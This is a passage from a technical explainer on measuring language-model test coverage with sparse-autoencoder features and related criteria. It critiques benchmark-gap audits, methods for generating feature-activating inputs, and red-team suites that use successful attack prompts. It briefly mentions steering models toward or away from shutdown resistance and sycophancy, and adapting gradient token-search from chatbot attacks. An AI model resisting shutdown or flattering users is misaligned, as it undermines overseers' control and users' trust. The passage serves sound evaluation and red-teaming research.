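The percentages also depend on the judge, which marked 31 per cent of Llama's features and 53 per cent of Gemma's as relevant to Natural Questions. Bohacek and colleagues point out that the benchmarks rank in almost the same order with both dictionaries, and suggest that relevance depends on the benchmark rather than the SAE. This is plausible, but the same judge used the same definitions both times, so its biases could also produce this agreement.

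To pick out individual gaps, they listed the features missing from a benchmark and asked Gemini a stricter question, which was whether any were "absolutely critical" for evaluating it. For AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, Gemini's choices included a feature for the thorough and objective assessment of evidence. For SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, they included a feature for instructions on how someone should behave. For LogicBench, Gemini chose a feature for the model explaining how different factors relate, which again may belong to the answer.

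Bohacek and colleagues used their web tool to examine these examples, but this does not show how often the judge is wrong. SocialIQA also may not need instructions on behaviour, since a test can include questions about how people will react without telling anyone what to do. Whether a gap is relevant therefore depends partly on what one thinks the benchmark should contain, and Gemini judged this from short labels.

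### Checking gaps against the questions

A gap is most convincing when someone has checked it against the benchmark itself. An analysis using Qwen's features found that compilation and computer security were among the most underrepresented topics in SWE-Bench, while web development, data plots and code testing were well covered. SWE-Bench takes its tasks from twelve software repositories, which include the web framework django, the plotting library matplotlib and the testing tool pytest, but no compiler or security project.

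Bohacek and colleagues searched MMLU for pairs of features that hardly ever occur together. One pair combined "Cuba" with invasions or military conflict, and another, historical events with Saudi Arabia and the Middle East. They took these as hints of the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Arab Spring, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions on either. Looking at pairs can reveal gaps that a count of single features misses, because a benchmark may cover Cuba and war separately. But the feature numbers for Qwen run to at least 159,486, which makes over 12 billion pairs, and most have no reason to occur together, so someone still has to recognize the few that represent a real topic.

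Other results in the same appendices show that feature labels can be misleading. "History articles" and "Medical studies and patients" are among the features MMLU covers worst, yet MMLU has whole sections on history and medicine. For the DeepSeek model, a feature labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry" is missing from all ten benchmarks, although MATH contains trigonometry problems. Either such a label is too broad for what the feature responds to, or the dictionary has several trigonometry features and the problems activate the others. A benchmark author who relied on the label alone would write trigonometry questions that the suite already has.

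*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so nobody can check directly how well an SAE has learned them. *Position* (2025) nevertheless defends SAEs as a way to discover unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. This makes them suitable for finding gaps in benchmarks. Someone who already suspects that SWE-Bench lacks security tasks can check the list of repositories without an SAE. An SAE is more useful for suggesting omissions they hadn't thought of, which they can then look for in the questions.

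### Scoring the model on each feature

Bohacek and colleagues also tried to find the features on which the model itself does badly. If $m(i)$ is the model's score on item $i$, from 0 to 1, and $s_{c,i}$ is the mean activation of feature $c$ over the item's tokens, then the performance score for that feature on one benchmark is

$$\frac{\sum_i m(i)\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

A feature's score on a benchmark is the model's accuracy, with each item weighted by how active the feature is on it. The feature's score for a suite is the unweighted average of its scores on the benchmarks in which it is active.

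Llama performed best on features related to coding and expressions of helpfulness. The features on which it performed worst included polite refusals, professional boundaries, cooking times, palindromes and the addition sign. Bohacek and colleagues read the contrast between helpfulness and refusal as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to please the user.

The difficulty of the items can produce such scores by itself. Here is a made-up case with four maths problems:

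| Problem | Steps needed | Correct? | Cooking feature | Train feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train journey | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| Short recipe | 1 | Yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| Long recipe | 6 | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| Banquet | 6 | No | 0.4 | 0 |

The cooking feature scores 0.1 and the train feature scores 1. But if the model fails every six-step problem regardless of subject, cooking has nothing to do with the errors. The same problem arises between benchmarks. Gemma solved only 5.3 per cent of the MATH problems, so a feature active only on MATH will usually score low regardless of what it represents.

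Another weakness of the result on refusals is that none of the ten benchmarks grades whether a refusal was appropriate. A low score for the refusal feature means that Llama answered fewer questions correctly when the feature was active. This could be because the questions were confusing or sensitive, and the score is little evidence of whether Llama refuses when it should.

To separate the effect of a concept from the difficulty of a question, one must change the concept and keep the rest of the question the same. Bohacek and colleagues ran one such test, on a feature for foreign languages and names that had a low score in Qwen. They wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times with the people unnamed and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. Qwen answered correctly in eight of the ten runs without names and three of the ten with them. If the names made no difference,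 a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The test also used only one problem. It had no version with names such as Tom and Peter, so it can't distinguish an effect of foreign names from an effect of having names at all.

### What the robustness checks establish

Bohacek and colleagues reran the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20 per cent of each benchmark's items. For Llama, the standard deviation was 0.014 for the performance scores and 0.025 for the coverage scores. For Gemma, it was 0.012 and 0.011. The scores therefore don't depend on a few items. But 0.025 is almost four times the printed cut-off for a missing feature, so it doesn't show how stable the list of missing features is. Dropping items also can't expose a false gap, because a feature that doesn't activate on any item won't activate on any subset. New questions from the same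 source would be a better test.

In another check, Bohacek and colleagues took the 100 best-scoring features and removed the 100 items most strongly associated with them. Llama's median performance score fell by 0.6 per cent. When they did the same for the 100 worst-scoring features, the median rose by 1.3 per cent. They conclude that the feature scores capture meaningful information about concepts. But a feature scores high because it is active on items that the model got right, so removing those items mostly removes correct answers. Removing the same number of correct answers at random would show whether the features add any information.

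They also repeated the analysis with Gemma's activations and SAE in place of Llama's. The score distributions had similar shapes and medians, and related features appeared at the extremes. Legal reasoning, for instance, was near the top in both. Some matches are loose, such as mathematical differentiation in Llama with "Numerical values, counts or measurements" in Gemma. With thousands of labels for each model, a reader can find many such pairs. The similar distributions are some evidence that coverage is uneven whichever SAE one uses, but they don't show that two SAEs reveal the same gaps.

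### Comparison with other methods

The study's appendices compare the feature scores with tools that test models for weaknesses in their behaviour. One of these, AutoDetect, uses language models to write questions in 116 categories and grade the answers. It found Llama weak in 43 categories, and the SAE method flagged 42 of these, which Bohacek and colleagues report as 98 per cent agreement. But the SAE method also flagged 73 categories that AutoDetect did not, for a total of 115. For Gemma it flagged all 116, so it was certain to include every weak category AutoDetect found.

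The method flags so many categories as weak because it finds so many weak features. It found over 10,000 in Gemma, or at least 62 per cent of the dictionary. Suppose a category matches five features, as in the printed examples, and counts as weak if at least one of them is weak. If the five were drawn at random, the category would be weak 99 per cent of the time. The number of weak features is also hard to reconcile with the stated rule, which uses the cut-off of $e^{-5}$ here too. Under that rule, most of Gemma's features would need a weighted accuracy below 0.7 per cent, far below even Gemma's result on MATH.

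Garak is a tool that sends a model adversarial prompts and checks its replies. It found Llama weak in three of the eleven categories used for comparison with the SAE method, which flagged those three and six more. One of the six covers requests that a model should refuse to answer. Bohacek and colleagues count this as a weakness that garak missed, but it may equally be a false alarm, because garak tested refusals directly and the ten benchmarks did not.

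EvalTree sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of skills and identifies branches where the model's accuracy is low. On MATH, it found the DeepSeek model weak at using Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The SAE method's worst features for the same model, across the ten benchmarks, included multi-digit numbers and code blocks in C#. A developer would probably find EvalTree's description easier to act on, but EvalTree can only describe skills that the benchmark already tests.

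Arena-Hard-Auto provides the only comparison for the coverage scores. It uses a language model to judge whether each prompt has qualities such as complexity or creativity. The model judged that every WinoGrande item required problem-solving, but the features matched to problem-solving had an average coverage score of 0.00 on WinoGrande, and 39 of them were missing. This may only mean that a problem can require reasoning without mentioning it. A more decisive test would delete every question on a known topic from a benchmark, then check whether the audit reports that topic as missing and how many other topics it wrongly reports as missing.

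## How can inputs be generated for features that no test activates?

A tester can give a language model the label of a missing feature, ask for texts on that subject, and keep the ones that activate the feature. *Less is Enough* does this with FAC Synthesis, which generated activating texts for 175 of the 214 missing features in its toxicity task. The study used these texts as training data, so its main results measure how much a model learns from them and don't directly measure whether they expose faults. Its activation rates still apply to test suites, because whether a text activates a feature doesn't depend on what the text is used for. Testers can also search a corpus, steer the generator, or optimize a prompt token by token.

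### From a missing feature to a new text

FAC Synthesis first subtracts the features that the existing texts activate from the reference set. GPT-4o mini labels each remaining feature from its ten strongest passages, each at most 32 tokens long. It may answer "Cannot Tell", and in a separate conversation it checks its own summary against the passages. The method then takes the missing features one at a time:

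1. A generator, by default Llama 3.1 8B, receives the label and example passages and writes a few candidate texts.
2. The SAE scores each candidate. The method keeps the one with the highest activation and the one with the lowest.
3. The generator receives the label again, now with this strong and weak pair as demonstrations, and writes another batch.
4. The method discards every text in this batch that doesn't exceed the activation threshold, ranks the rest by activation, and keeps the top ones.

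The pair helps because a label is usually less specific than the feature it describes. Many texts fit the label "ingredient lists", and contrasting two of them shows the generator which kind activates the feature. The generator has no access to the model's activations, so its only information about the feature comes from the label and the examples.

Feature 286, from the study's instruction-following task, is a harmless example. The passages that activate it include "1/4 cup fish sauce — 2 cloves", and its label describes cooking ingredient lists with explicit quantities. With invented candidates and activation values, and a threshold of 1, the procedure might go like this:

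| Batch | Candidate | Activation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What should I cook tonight? | 0 | Weak example |
| First | List what goes into a vegetable soup. | 0.4 | Dropped |
| First | Adapt this for six: 1 onion, 2 cloves of garlic. | 2.8 | Strong example |
| Second | Convert to grams: 1/4 cup sugar, 3 cloves of garlic. | 3.1 | Kept |
| Second | Is 1 cup of soy sauce too much for 2 cups of stock? | 1.2 | Passes, but ranks lower |
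| Second | Which pan is best for rice? | 0 | Dropped |

The real text the study prints for feature 286 is a request for five vegetarian dinner party recipes, followed by a long answer. The ingredients appear only in the answer, so a test suite that measures coverage on prompts alone might still miss the feature after adding this request. The label may also be too broad. Seven of the ten passages end in "cloves" or "cloves of", which suggests that the feature is for counting garlic cloves. The one ingredient list printed from the answer runs from phyllo dough to cardamom and gives no quantities.

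The study requires the strong example to reach the activation threshold, but the default threshold is 0, so even a text that doesn't activate the feature qualifies. A tester who copies the method should require a value above 0, because otherwise the "strong" example may give the generator no information about the feature.

### How many missing features the texts reach

To find out whether the pair is worth the trouble, *Less is Enough* compared the full method with a one-step version that prompts the generator without it. The table gives the number of missing features that each version activated at a threshold of 0, worked out from the published percentages:

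| Task | Missing features | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 214 | 149 | 175 |
| Reward modelling | 312 | 239 | 274 |
| Instruction following | 2,004 | 1,707 | 1,831 |
| Sycophancy | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Survival instinct (resisting shutdown) | 7 | 3 | 5 |

On the three larger tasks, the label alone is enough to activate most of the features that the two-step version activates. At a threshold of 2, the two-step version still activates more toxicity features, 87 compared with 68. Part of this gain may come from extra attempts, since the two-step version generates two batches for each feature. If each candidate has a 20 per cent chance of activating the feature, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent with five candidates and 89 per cent with ten. A fair comparison would give both versions the same total number of candidates.

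Wrong summaries reduce coverage, but by less than the number of wrong summaries would suggest. The researchers replaced 20 per cent of the feature summaries with those of other features chosen at random. Coverage of the missing toxicity features fell from 81.8 to 70.6 per cent, a loss of 24 features. About 43 of the 214 features would have had a wrong summary, and the method would normally have activated about 35 of those. So about 11 of them were probably still activated, perhaps accidentally by texts written for other features. Cutting the summaries short instead of swapping them reduced coverage by only 6 features.

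In a second round, the researchers trained a model on the first set of texts and found 113 features still missing. New texts activated 72 of these, or 64 per cent, compared with 82 per cent in the ordinary toxicity run. The lower rate may mean that the first round had already covered the features that are easiest to activate, although training changed the model between rounds, so the 113 are not simply the features that remained from the first list.

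### What models learned from the texts

In the toxicity task, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to separate toxic user queries from safe ones. They added 200 generated texts to the training data and tested the classifier on 2,853 real queries, of which 7.33 per cent were toxic. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic queries that the classifier flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging a query is lowered. On these queries, random guessing would score about 7 out of 100 and a perfect classifier would score 100.

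The AUPRC rose from 38.97 for the baseline to 62.60 with FAC Synthesis. The method also scored highest on the other tasks. The last two columns give the correlation between feature coverage and task score:

| Task and measure | Baseline | FAC Synthesis | Best alternative | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection, AUPRC | 38.97 | 62.60 | 58.83 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reward modelling, accuracy | 62.90 | 76.22 | 72.75 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
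| Steering sycophancy, control rate | 16.67 | 40.67 | 28.00 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Steering survival instinct, control rate | −2.00 | 40.00 | 23.33 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Instruction following, win rate | 1.80 | 21.26 | 11.06 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

(The control rate is the difference in accuracy between pushing the model's activations towards a behaviour and pushing them away from it. The win rate is the share of answers that a judge model prefers to those of GPT-4 Turbo.)

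Other tables in the same study give 49.12 for toxicity detection with FAC Synthesis because the researchers trained the classifier differently. They got 62.60 with LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to its layers, and 49.12 by freezing the whole model and training only the classifier on top of it. The study's ablations don't all use the same setting, so readers need to check which one applies before comparing figures.

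The baseline scores 38.97 in both settings, with the same standard deviation of 2.74, but training on the full human-written dataset gives 49.59 with LoRA and 44.31 without. The researchers probably didn't retrain the baseline with LoRA. If so, the gain of 23.6 points includes whatever LoRA itself contributes. Comparisons within one setting are safer. FAC Synthesis beats the full human-written dataset by 13.0 points with LoRA and 4.8 without. It beats the best rival data-generation method by 3.8 points with LoRA, where the standard deviations are about 4 points, and by 3.7 without, where they are below 1. The frozen-model result is therefore more convincing, although its headline figure is lower.

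The correlation of 0.95 is hard to judge because the text doesn't give the number of datasets behind it. An appendix gives the same correlation as about 0.93. If each of the ten toxicity-detection rows in the main comparison supplied one point, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a Pearson correlation of 0.95 would run from 0.80 to 0.99 under the usual assumptions. With five points, it would run from 0.42 to nearly 1, and a single swap between neighbouring datasets in otherwise identical rankings would give a Spearman correlation of 0.90.

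Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that coverage causes the improvement. The researchers also told the generator to write "overtly toxic" queries of 5 to 60 words in a casual tone, with slang and small grammar mistakes. Such texts might train a good toxicity classifier whichever features they activate. As a partial control, the researchers generated texts for randomly chosen SAE features, and the classifier scored 50.61, well below 62.60. But a random feature is often irrelevant to toxicity (one in the study responds to the word "According"), so the control changes both the relevance of the features and whether they were missing. Testing texts for relevant features that the data already covered would isolate the effect of targeting missing features.

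The best evidence for coverage comes from an experiment in which the researchers aimed at only some of the missing features. These are the scores for three of the four shares they tried, with the toxicity classifier trained on the frozen model:

| Missing features targeted | Toxicity AUPRC | Reward-modelling accuracy | Instruction-following win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.60 | 68.64 | 10.19 |
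| 60% | 46.62 | 71.64 | 18.06 |
| 100% | 49.12 | 74.76 | 21.26 |

For toxicity, they also tried 90 per cent, and the score rose at every step. With one text per feature, though, a larger share of features also means more texts, about 64 at 30 per cent and 214 at 100 per cent. So they repeated the experiment with 200 texts at every share. The scores were slightly higher than with one text per feature, and they still rose with the share of features. At 30 per cent, using about three texts per feature instead of one added little. Covering more features therefore seems to matter more than adding more texts per feature, at least for training. The first 30 per cent of the features account for about two thirds of the total gain over the baseline, so returns diminish as more features are covered.

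The activation threshold also matters. The researchers tried 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4. AUPRC rose between thresholds of 1 and 2, which they attribute to the removal of weak and noisy activations. At 4, so few features remained on the list that the results got worse. People writing test prompts have a similar reason to require more than minimal activation, because a prompt that barely activates a feature probably has little to do with the feature's concept.

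The choice of generator also affected the results. Llama 3.1 8B produced better training texts than GPT-4o mini at all five sampling temperatures (settings for how random the output is), with scores of 46.4 to 49.1 against 44.6 to 45.0. The study's explanation is that Llama matched the model being trained. GPT-4o mini might also have softened the toxic queries it was supposed to write, which would be a problem for a red team using any heavily safety-trained generator.

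Finally, the researchers took the texts written by Llama for Llama's own missing features and trained three models on them. The frozen-model score rose from 38.97 to 49.12 for Llama, from 27.66 to 47.23 for Mistral 7B and from 51.44 to 68.20 for Qwen2 7B. When they varied the source of the features, Qwen did 1.6 to 5.1 points better with Llama's features than with its own, and Llama did best with Mistral's. They infer that the three models share a feature space. That may be true, but good examples of toxic queries would help any of these models even if their features had nothing in common. A tester needs evidence that prompts written for Llama's missing features also activate the corresponding missing features in Qwen, which improved scores after training can't provide.

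Gains were small on tasks that need long reasoning. Llama's accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K rose from 83.78 to 84.53 per cent, and its score on a programming benchmark didn't change. The researchers suspect that such abilities depend on features spread over several layers, which an SAE for a single layer can't capture. A tester who writes prompts from one layer's unactivated features may overlook these abilities too.

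### Searching, steering and optimizing

A feature is missing relative to a corpus when some text in the corpus activates it but no test does. The easiest way to cover the feature is to find that text and add it to the suite. Doing this for every missing feature would bring coverage to 100 per cent at the same threshold, without generating any inputs. FAC Synthesis also uses retrieved passages, as examples in its prompts.

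Generation is still useful where the corpus has only one or two activating texts, or only fragments that make poor test prompts. It also helps when a public corpus may have been in the tested model's training data. Searching a corpus can also mislead a tester about what the feature responds to. If every activating text in the corpus is a French recipe, the feature might respond to French, to recipes, or to both, and copying more of these texts won't show which. *ADAPT* (2026) gives this as a reason to construct inputs, which can avoid the accidental associations of a fixed corpus.

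In steering, the tester adds the feature's direction to the model's activations at the SAE's layer while the model writes, which makes words connected with the feature's concept more likely. This could help with a poorly labelled feature, because the tester can use the direction even if nobody can describe it. The tester must then run the finished text through the model again without steering, because steering itself activates the feature. Some texts will fail this check, since a direction that makes the model write about a concept need not be active when the model reads about it. The strength of steering also matters. In the steering experiments in *Less is Enough*, moderate strength improved the results for most of the training sets, but greater strength made them worse.

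A tester can also dispense with the generator and search for a prompt that activates the feature as strongly as possible. Researchers did this for image models first, under the name activation maximization. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the problem as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

where $x$ is the input and $f(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit. The model's weights stay fixed. One computes how a small change to each part of the input would change the activation, moves the input a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. This can stop at an input that is better than all its near neighbours but far from the best, so a failed search doesn't prove that no activating input exists.

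The method suits images because a pixel can get slightly brighter, but a word in a prompt can't move slightly from "onion" towards "garlic". *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) avoids this problem by optimizing the vector that the language model BERT receives in place of a word. However, the resulting vector may not match any word, in which case no user could produce it by typing.

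Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched only over real tokens. They adapted a technique for attacking chatbots that uses gradients to pick out promising token replacements, tries them, and keeps the best. This search tends to produce gibberish on its own, so their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), also scores each prompt's fluency and looks for the best trade-offs between activation and fluency. For the garlic feature, "cloves 2 cloves 1/4 cloves" might produce an activation of 6 and "Add 2 cloves of garlic" an activation of 3. EPO would keep both, because the first activates the feature more strongly and the second is more fluent. It would drop a prompt that was less fluent than the second and also activated the feature less. A tester can then choose the prompt with the highest activation that still reads like something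 a person would write.

*ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard set of tasks for generating such inputs, with SAE features among the targets. Its variants of EPO use a language model to help with the search or to rewrite parts of the prompt so that it reads better. It also notes that methods that rewrite prompts without gradients produce fluent text but can't target a chosen activation. FAC Synthesis partly addresses this by checking the activation afterwards, but the generator must still activate the target by chance at least once.

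Optimized prompts may be a poor substitute for ordinary ones even when they activate the right feature. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that they consist of tokens rare in ordinary text. Given only the model's activations, simple classifiers could distinguish these prompts from natural ones, although the outputs were functionally similar. If the model's other activations are so unusual, its response is weak evidence of what it does when a normal user raises the same subject. This matters less to a red team concerned with deliberate attacks, since attackers use such prompts too.

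### Features that no prompt may reach

Some code can't run on any input. Suppose the parcel program from the first section gains these lines:

```
if weight > 20:
    raise ValueError("too heavy")
if weight > 25:
    cost = cost + 8
```

The last line never runs, because the program has already stopped for every parcel over 20 kg. Programmers call such a branch infeasible. Here a reader can prove that the branch is infeasible from the two conditions, but no procedure can decide for every program whether a branch is infeasible.

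A feature can be unreachable in a similar way. The legal-language feature in the first section had the direction (−0.6, −0.8), and in one version its bias had dropped to −10. The vector (−6.6, −8.8) would activate it, since the products sum to 11 and adding the bias leaves 1. That vector is more than five times as long as the one for "simmer". If no text makes the model produce anything like it, no prompt can activate the feature, even though the SAE's arithmetic allows it. A search over continuous input vectors might still find input vectors that produce it, and the tester might then wrongly conclude that some prompt can activate the feature.

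The SAE is usually at fault in such a case. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* includes an experiment on artificial data whose true features are all known. The data consists of a million vectors, each built from 5 of 100 known directions chosen at random, so each direction appears in about 50,000 vectors. If an SAE feature stays at zero on that data, a shortage of examples can't be the reason. This check isn't possible with a real model because its true features aren't known.

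Other features stay missing only because the tester doesn't count the tokens that activate them, such as those in the chat template or the model's refusals. New prompts won't cover these features, but the tester can remove them from the reference set or change which tokens count.

Some of the remaining features respond to text but hardly ever to natural text, such as a feature for one garbled string from a badly formatted website. Optimization might find a prompt that activates such a feature, and the tester must decide whether to cover it. Someone testing a customer-service chatbot could reasonably leave it out.

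Unlike a programmer checking for unreachable code, someone testing a language model can seldom prove that a feature is unreachable. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens. A single activating prompt proves that a feature is reachable. Failed prompts can't prove that it is unreachable, but they can limit the estimate of how often it activates. If 30,000 independent prompts from one source all fail, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 prompts from that source activate the feature. Prompts from another source might activate it easily.

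She should therefore record such features as "not reached", list the methods she tried, and keep the features in the reference set unless she has a separate reason to remove them. FAC Synthesis failed to activate 39 of the 214 missing toxicity features at a threshold of 0. If it had excluded these as unreachable, it could have reported that the new texts filled every gap, even though each of the 39 activates on at least one text in the reference corpus.

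## Does higher feature coverage find more harmful behaviour?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured the SAE feature coverage of several test suites and counted the distinct harmful behaviours each suite reveals. *Less is Enough* reports a correlation of 0.95 between the coverage of training data and the score of a classifier trained on it, but this is weak evidence about how many faults a test suite finds.

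The nearest evidence comes from two related kinds of measure. One counts directions in a model's activations that researchers derived from harmful prompts. It clearly gives higher scores to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, but it's much less clear that it gives higher scores to prompts that expose faults than to ordinary harmful prompts. The other kind counts neurons, and its scores correlate fairly well with the variety of a test suite but hardly differ between inputs that cause errors and inputs that don't.

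### Counting directions derived from harmful prompts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, proposed six coverage criteria for suites that test whether a model refuses harmful requests. These criteria don't use an SAE. Wei and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts, the calibration set, through the model and recorded an activation vector for each. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on. They kept the first 64 directions, called components. The activation of component $j$ on prompt $x$ is

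$$f_j(x) = v_j^T\,(h(x) - \mu_0)$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's activation vector, $\mu_0$ is the mean vector of the calibration set and $v_j$ is the component's direction. For example, let the mean be (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with the vector (7, 6) differs from the mean by (5, 5), and its activation is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. With Wei and colleagues' threshold of 5, this prompt covers the component.

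| Criterion | What it counts | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Feature Coverage | Components that at least one prompt activates | Threshold of 5 |
| Top-K Feature Coverage | Components that are among the strongest for at least one prompt | Strongest 2 |
| Feature Intensity Coverage | Levels of activation reached, averaged over components | 10 levels |
| Semantic Cluster Coverage | Groups of similar calibration prompts that at least one test prompt falls into | 32 groups |
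| Pairwise Concept Coverage | Pairs of components active on the same prompt | Threshold of 2.5 |
| Cluster Boundary Coverage | Groups with at least one test prompt far from the group's centre | Distance of 8 |

All six measures are shares of a fixed total. Safety Feature Coverage, called basic coverage here, is the closest to feature coverage because it counts each item in a reference set as either covered or not. Pairwise Concept Coverage partly addresses the problem raised in the first section, that a test suite can cover every unit and still miss most combinations.

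Components differ from SAE features in ways that matter for coverage. A feature is zero on most texts, whereas almost every prompt has some activation on every component, so the count depends heavily on the threshold. The size of the calibration set also limits the number of components. A hundred vectors yield at most 99, while an SAE's dictionary has tens of thousands of features. Wei and colleagues also report results for 128 components, which would need a larger calibration set than the one they describe. Finally, the sign of a component is arbitrary. In the example above, a prompt with the vector (−3, −4) has an activation of −7 and doesn't cover the component. PCA could equally well have returned the direction as (−0.6, −0.8), in which case this prompt would have covered the component and the first one wouldn't. The study's text calls the activation a magnitude, so the code may ignore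 the sign, but the printed formula doesn't.

### Which prompts raise coverage

The main experiment used three open chat models of about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. The harmful prompts came from two benchmarks, SorryBench (44 categories of harm) and ORBench-Toxic (ten). Wei and colleagues drew a starting suite from each benchmark and enlarged it in four ways, always by the same number of prompts. They added ordinary harmful prompts from the same benchmark, paraphrases, harmless instructions from the public dataset Alpaca, or attack prompts that had already drawn a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage change from the starting suite, averaged over the three models and all the criteria of each kind. The five neuron criteria are older and include Pei and colleagues' neuron coverage.

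| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless instructions | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful attack prompts | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

The clearest result comes from adding harmless instructions, which on SorryBench raised average coverage by 21.56 per cent under the neuron criteria but only 0.76 per cent under RACC. All five neuron criteria rose more with harmless instructions than with further harmful prompts, so a red team that used them to choose prompts would favour harmless ones, such as recipe requests and grammar questions.

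One of the five measures, which counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons, may sometimes do little more than count prompts. For Qwen on SorryBench, it was exactly 200, rose by exactly 25 per cent with every kind of addition, and didn't change when Wei and colleagues replaced prompts instead of adding them. We would see the same results if the suite had 200 prompts, each addition had 50, and every prompt had its own pattern.

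Adding harmless instructions to a suite of harmful requests brings in new content, so a measure of general variety should rise. Feature coverage over a whole dictionary would rise too, because a recipe activates cooking features. The result supports using a narrower reference set. A red team that counts only harm-related features would probably get figures closer to RACC's.

The attack prompts are more relevant to finding faults, but the evidence from them is weaker. Adding them raised RACC's average by 17.89 per cent on ORBench, while adding the same number of ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 11.02 per cent. Making the suite larger therefore accounts for about three fifths of the increase on ORBench, and about three quarters on SorryBench. The neuron average also rose more with attack prompts than with ordinary ones on both benchmarks, but by a smaller margin.

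Basic coverage doesn't show even this advantage consistently. On SorryBench it rose by 5.01 per cent with attack prompts and 5.18 per cent with ordinary ones, which is a tie because the difference is less than a tenth of one component. The average also hides differences between the models. Attack prompts added more than ordinary ones for Llama (9.22 against 5.23 per cent) but less for Vicuna (4.59 against 9.51). Qwen's starting suite had already activated 99 per cent of its components, which left almost no room for an increase. Wei and colleagues used the same threshold of 5 for all three models, and it was evidently too low for Qwen. On ORBench, attack prompts raised basic coverage more than ordinary ones, by 8.58 against 6.38 per cent.

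The advantage also seems to depend on the run. Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on Vicuna with three settings for each of the six criteria on both benchmarks, making 36 comparisons. They write that, for the three criteria that treat components individually, attack prompts consistently raised coverage more than ordinary extra prompts across settings, but their tables show the opposite. Across all six criteria, attack prompts added less coverage in 29 of the 36 comparisons, more in four, and the same in three. For example, with a threshold of 8 for basic coverage on SorryBench, ordinary prompts added 37.97 per cent and attack prompts added 3.39 per cent.

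Random sampling of the prompts may explain some of this. The study reports results for Vicuna on SorryBench with default settings in three places, and RACC's average favours the attack prompts by 0.01, 0.29 and 4.44 percentage points. If the same experiment can give such different margins, the 1.85-point advantage in the table above is hard to interpret, because the tables don't include a measure of spread.

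Even a large and stable advantage would not show that seeking higher coverage finds more harmful behaviour. Wei and colleagues picked attack prompts that had already worked and then measured their coverage, whereas a tester knows the coverage of her prompts and wants to know whether they will work. If successful prompts tend to be unusual, and unusual prompts raise coverage, then the successful ones will score well in an experiment like this one. But a tester who selects prompts for coverage may mostly collect unusual prompts that fail.

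### Calibration and test prompts from the same benchmark

Wei and colleagues drew the calibration and test prompts from the same benchmarks. No prompt was in both sets, but prompts within a benchmark often share a style as well as a subject. The harmless instructions came from elsewhere, so RACC's insensitivity to them could mean either that the components represent harm or that they represent the phrasing used in SorryBench and ORBench. Testing harmful prompts from a third source, or harmless prompts written in the style of the benchmarks, would help to separate the two explanations.

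The components may represent subject matter more than harm. PCA finds what varies within the calibration set. Every prompt in that set is harmful, so harmfulness hardly varies, and the largest differences are likely to be between topics, such as weapons and fraud. Wei and colleagues' examples fit this. In the starting suite for Vicuna on ORBench, the prompt that added most to Pairwise Concept Coverage was "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" This is a reasonable question, yet it activated 24 components together, which makes 276 pairs.

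Covering a range of topics is still useful, and RACC is higher for suites that do so. In one test, Wei and colleagues built suites of 100 ORBench prompts from two, five or ten categories of harm. Compared with two categories, RACC's average was 21.01 per cent higher with five and 52.23 per cent higher with ten, while the neuron average changed by −3.93 and +1.12 per cent. Because the suites were the same size, this is better evidence than the enlarged suites provide. But the test varied only the categories of the prompts. It didn't record how many kinds of harmful answer the models gave, and a suite covering all ten categories would find none if the model refused every prompt.

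Another test shows what the method is likely to miss. Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories at a time, then measured suites of 100 prompts drawn from both categories, one of them, or neither. Compared with suites that matched both, the average score was 10.13 per cent lower when one category matched and 25.10 per cent lower when neither did. They reasonably take this as confirmation that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on, but it also means that a kind of harm missing from the calibration set adds less to the score, so a suite that omits it loses little. Coverage is meant to find what testers forgot, which a list of harms drawn up in advance does poorly. An SAE might do better because its dictionary comes from a broad corpus. This advantage shrinks if a language model then narrows the dictionary to features whose labels look harmful, since that model also has to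 identify the harm.

### Choosing prompts by how much coverage they add

Wei and colleagues also used RACC to decide which prompts to run first. This is closer to what a tester would do, because coverage is measured before the result is known.

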